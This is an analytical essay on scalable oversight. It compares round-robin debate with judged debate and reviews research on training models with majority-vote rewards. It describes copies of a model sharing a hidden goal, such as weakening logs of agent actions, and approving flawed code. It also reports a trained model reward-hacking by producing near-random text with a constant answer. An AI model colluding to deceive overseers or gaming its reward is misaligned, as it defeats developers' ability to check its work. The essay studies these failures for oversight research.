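### Round-robin debate as a supervisor

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten part of a payment system, and the developers can't follow the code well enough to tell whether it is safe to install. They give the code to five copies of one model, which discuss it for three rounds and then vote unanimously to approve it.

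The vote is reassuring only if the copies would have noticed a problem and reported it. Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so all five may overlook the same flaw. They may also share a goal that the developers don't have, such as weakening the logs of what AI agents do, and so could notice the flaw but approve the code anyway. Fifty copies would give the same result as five, and nobody the developers trust would have checked the code.

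Adding a different model to a round-robin debate may not be enough, because a model that finds the flaw still loses the vote if it fails to persuade the others. In a judged debate, a single critic can show the flaw to the judge, whose decision doesn't depend on how many models agree. The developers could read the round-robin transcript and decide, but they would then be acting as the judge.

### Rewards for agreeing

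The original round-robin method has no rewards, so developers who wanted to train a model with it would have to add them. If they had no answer key, the obvious choice would be to reward answers that match the group's.

The gem problem shows what this would encourage. Each of two agents answers either 595, which is correct, or 225. Under an agreement rule, each earns 1 if their answers match and 0 if they don't. Under the zero-sum rule of judged debate, their rewards add up to 1, and each earns 0.5 if their answers match. Suppose that when the answers differ, the judge picks 595 in 80 percent of debates if it can follow the objection to 225, and in half if it can't. The table gives agent A's reward first.

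| Answers | Agreement rule | Zero-sum, judge follows the objection | Zero-sum, judge cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 595 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A says 595, B says 225 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A says 225, B says 595 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both say 225 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Under the agreement rule, it is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to say 225, because an agent that switched alone would lose its whole reward. It is also an equilibrium for both to say 595, the correct answer, but the rewards don't favor it over 225. Adding more agents would not help, because if the reward goes to whoever matches the majority and all the others say 225, an agent that says 595 still earns nothing.

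If the agents agree on the wrong answer, 225, and the judge can follow the objection to it, an agent that switches to the right answer, 595, raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.8. Agreement on the wrong answer is therefore not an equilibrium with such a judge. If the judge picks the right side with probability q, switching to the right answer changes the agent's reward by q − 0.5. This change is zero when the judge can only guess and negative when the judge tends to prefer the wrong side.

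The rule matters even when the agents don't know which answer is right. During training, a model that usually answers 225 will sometimes write the correct answer, 595, by chance. The agreement rule makes 595 less likely in future, while a judge who can follow the argument makes it more likely. This assumes that the debaters are trying to win and don't cooperate to mislead the judge.

### Training a model on its own majority

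Researchers have trained models with rewards for agreement, usually by voting without discussion. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 solutions to each test question and treated the most common answer as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of those solutions, giving a reward of 1 to each solution that matched that answer and 0 to the others. The model never saw the real answers, and the researchers repeated the vote as the model changed.

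Training on the majority answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9 to 40.2 percent, and its average over four tests from 31.1 to 54.9 percent. Its score on one of the four, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. On the math test MATH-500, the method worked almost as well as training on the correct answers.

A model can improve this much without learning to solve anything new. Suppose its most frequent answer is right on 60 of 100 questions and appears in 45 percent of its solutions to them. On the other 40 questions, its most frequent answer is wrong, and the right one appears in 10 percent of solutions. A single solution is right 31 percent of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its most frequent answer, accuracy rises to 60 percent, but the model loses the right answers it sometimes gave to the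 40 harder questions.

This explanation doesn't account for all the gains, because it would limit the trained model to the accuracy of the original model's vote. In one experiment, the trained model's single answers beat that vote by more than 20 points. The models also improved on tests they had not trained on, so some of what they learned must have carried over between questions.

Zuo and colleagues also found that rewards can often be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. At the start of training on the AIME, the majority answer was right only 37 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. A high share of correct rewards doesn't show that training favors the right answer. Suppose ten solutions contain one right answer, two copies of one wrong answer and seven different wrong answers. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer. Seven of the ten rewards are correct,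 because the other seven wrong solutions receive 0. But the right solution also receives 0, and the only two solutions that receive a positive reward are wrong.

### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same Qwen model in a similar way on three larger sets of problems. With two of the sets, the model's best results on other tests matched those from training on correct answers. With the third, 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did in training on correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

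The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy earns the maximum reward under the agreement rule because the final answers always match.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a mathematical explanation. Let p be the share of a model's solutions that give the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for changing the model. An update that made the best possible use of the reward would raise p to:

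p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β is 1, three such updates raise a majority of 40 percent to 64, 83 and then 93 percent, though real updates go only part of the way. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a wrong majority grows as fast as a right one. He and colleagues proved that p approaches 100 percent if the first majority answer stays in the lead and every update increases its share. They also varied the training settings extensively, but nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps.

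The assumption that the first majority stays in the lead can be too optimistic. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems for three models. The models could already solve 44.5 percent of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7 percent from scratch, and their accuracy fell on 21.6 percent. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, even though its overall score rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. On the MATH-500 problems that it got worse at or never solved, the right answer won about 58 percent of the early votes but almost none by the last third of training. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems.

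Keeping the answers varied slows this process but doesn't correct it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves, in a simplified model of training on one problem, that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order of popularity, so the right answer can survive but can't overtake a wrong majority. In the paper's MATH-500 experiment, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 samples was right, but any single sample was less likely to be right.

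### Training on the result of a debate

A discussion before the vote might produce a better reward. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a small model debate each question for two rounds, then trained the model to prefer replies that matched the final majority over replies that didn't. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, debate accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 32.8 to 59.7 percent. Training on the correct answers instead of the majority answers generally gave similar results.

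The researchers also trained the same model on votes held before any discussion. This raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH by 3.7 points, compared with 17.1 points for the debate version. The debate version also included the other agents' replies in the training prompts, so the better vote may not explain the whole difference.

These gains don't show that debate prevents collapse. Samanta and colleagues collected the debates before training, on 1,500 questions per dataset, so the model could not change its own labels as it learned. They acknowledge that the base model must be competent enough for agreement to be meaningful, and that the method could amplify existing biases.

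In *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) repeated the cycle by putting the trained model back into the debates. The first round raised average accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of math word problems, by 8.9 points across six models. That round produced nearly all of the available gains, and models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy after the second round.

Discussion can also make the reward worse. In early tests, the researchers ran debates among three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original debate prompt. In 28 percent of these debates, agents switched to another agent's wrong answer without adding any reasoning, which can turn a correct majority into an incorrect training label. The researchers reduced this copying with a prompt that told each agent to criticize two other replies and add a new step of reasoning before changing its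 answer.

### When agreement is a usable signal

Training on agreement works best when the model's first majority answers are mostly right. The number of training problems also matters. When He et al. trained a small Qwen model for 600 steps, it stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a few problems change the model only locally, while many push it toward a general habit of agreeing with itself.

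A later experiment trained the model on 32 problems for which almost all the first majority answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers to these problems was correct, but the model had still improved on two other math tests. Training on agreement can evidently improve general skills or habits while reinforcing false answers to the training questions. Those improvements do little for oversight, because the training questions might be the ones the developers needed answered.

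Shafayat and colleagues could find a good point to stop training before collapse with correct answers to just 1 percent of the problems. They also kept training stable by taking all the labels from the original model, and delayed collapse by using only the third of problems with the strongest majorities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that separating the reward from the current model reduces collapse. Of these remedies, only the correct answers used for early stopping show whether a particular majority is right.

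Checking the answers more directly addresses the problem of a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem and uses external tools to correct it. He et al. had models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution to such a puzzle is much easier than finding one. The models tried to exploit this check at first, but then recovered and kept improving.

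All these studies used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell that training had gone wrong. Developers without an answer key would see only that agreement was rising. The studies also didn't test models with a shared hidden aim, and a reward for agreement would give such models no reason to abandon that aim.

### Judged debate when only the answer matters

When a user only wants the right answer and nobody needs to supervise or train a model, judged debate can be a poor choice because it gives the final decision to a judge who may know less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, for example, model judges that saw debates about stories they could not read were less accurate than a model judge that could read them. Hiding the story is useful for testing supervision, but a user who only wants the answer should ask the model that has read it.

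A simple calculation shows when a judge would help. Let a be the probability that the model's first answer is right. Let m be the probability that the judge rejects a right answer, and c the probability that the judge replaces a wrong answer with the right one. The final accuracy is:

a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × c

The judge improves on the model only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × m, where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the judge corrects, and m is the share of its right answers that the judge rejects. Suppose the model is right 85 percent of the time and the judge rejects one right answer in ten. These rejections lower accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, so the judge would have to correct 57 percent of the model's wrong answers to offset the loss. If the model were right only half the time, correcting 10 percent would be enough. Correction is harder when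 a question has many possible answers, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one.

Another drawback of assigned positions is that half the speeches argue for something false when a question has two possible answers and each debater must defend one. A debate with three speeches per side uses six replies, three of them for the wrong answer, and the judge has to read them all. The same number of replies could instead provide six independent answers for a vote. For a user who just wants the answer, the false case is useful only if it happens to expose a mistake.

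A judge can still be useful when checking is easier than answering. For example, a program can test a proposed solution to an integral by comparing numerical values at a few points. A judge can also help when the right answer is in the minority, if it can recognize that answer. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided 128 answers to each question from a small Qwen model into 16 groups and let each group cast one vote. On a large multiple-choice test, the majority was right 40.7 percent of the time, but at least one group was right 44.7 percent of the time. A perfect judge choosing among the groups' answers could have gained 4 points. A method that gave more influence to groups with stronger internal agreement gained 1.5 points without a judge.

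A judge too weak to make the final decision well can still be useful in training, where developers keep the model's answers and not the judge's. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the trained model solved more problems than its judge could.

### Evidence cited for the wrong procedure

Choi and colleagues found that discussion added little or nothing to a vote, but they tested agents without opposing rewards or a weaker judge. Their result is therefore not evidence that judged debate fails. Du and colleagues found that discussion made biographies more accurate. This is not evidence that a weak judge can supervise a strong model, because no judge had to decide between competing claims.

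Some papers nevertheless group the two procedures together. Samanta and colleagues cite both Du and colleagues and the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues as multi-agent debate frameworks that use consensus across models to improve reliability. This description fits Du and colleagues' framework, but debaters in the 2018 proposal compete for a judge's verdict and don't have to reach a consensus. The mistake appears only in the background discussion. The experiments use round-robin debate, and the paper describes their procedure clearly.

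Sakai and colleagues discuss *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* under the heading of multi-agent debate and ensemble consensus. They say that debate can expose factual errors, which is a fair reading of the paper, but they also warn that agents in multi-agent debate may converge on a wrong answer under social pressure. That problem can't arise in the same form when debaters have to keep their assigned answers until the judge decides. This doesn't affect Sakai and colleagues' results, because their experiments don't involve debate.

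### Findings that apply to both

Some findings about one procedure also apply to the other, because both depend on models criticizing each other's reasoning. These findings mostly concern what individual models can do, such as spotting an error or resisting a bad argument, and not the accuracy of a whole procedure.

The clearest example is the ability to criticize a solution. Liu and colleagues showed that it helps agents gain from discussion, and the critic in a judged debate needs it too. Liu and colleagues' method of training on conflicting solutions might therefore produce better critics for judged debate, but those critics would still need a reason to report what they found.

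Shared mistakes weaken both kinds of debate. In round-robin debate, they make extra votes less valuable. In judged debate, a critic that is a copy of the proposer may overlook the same flaw, so the judge hears no objection. A reward for finding mistakes encourages the critic to look harder, but it may still miss the flaw. Evidence about which models make different mistakes therefore helps in choosing both round-robin teams and critics.

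Both procedures also suffer when models mistake length for quality. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that agents in round-robin debates preferred the longer of two conflicting explanations even when its logic was weak. Kenton and colleagues' judge had the same weakness, so their critic needed a word limit. A test of whether a model can ignore length would be relevant to either procedure.

In both kinds of training, the reward can rise while accuracy falls, but the remedies for one only partly work for the other. Labels fixed before training helped Shafayat and colleagues because the reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the label, so the model could not increase its reward by sounding convincing. A fixed judge doesn't offer the same protection, because it reads the whole argument and the model can learn what persuades it.
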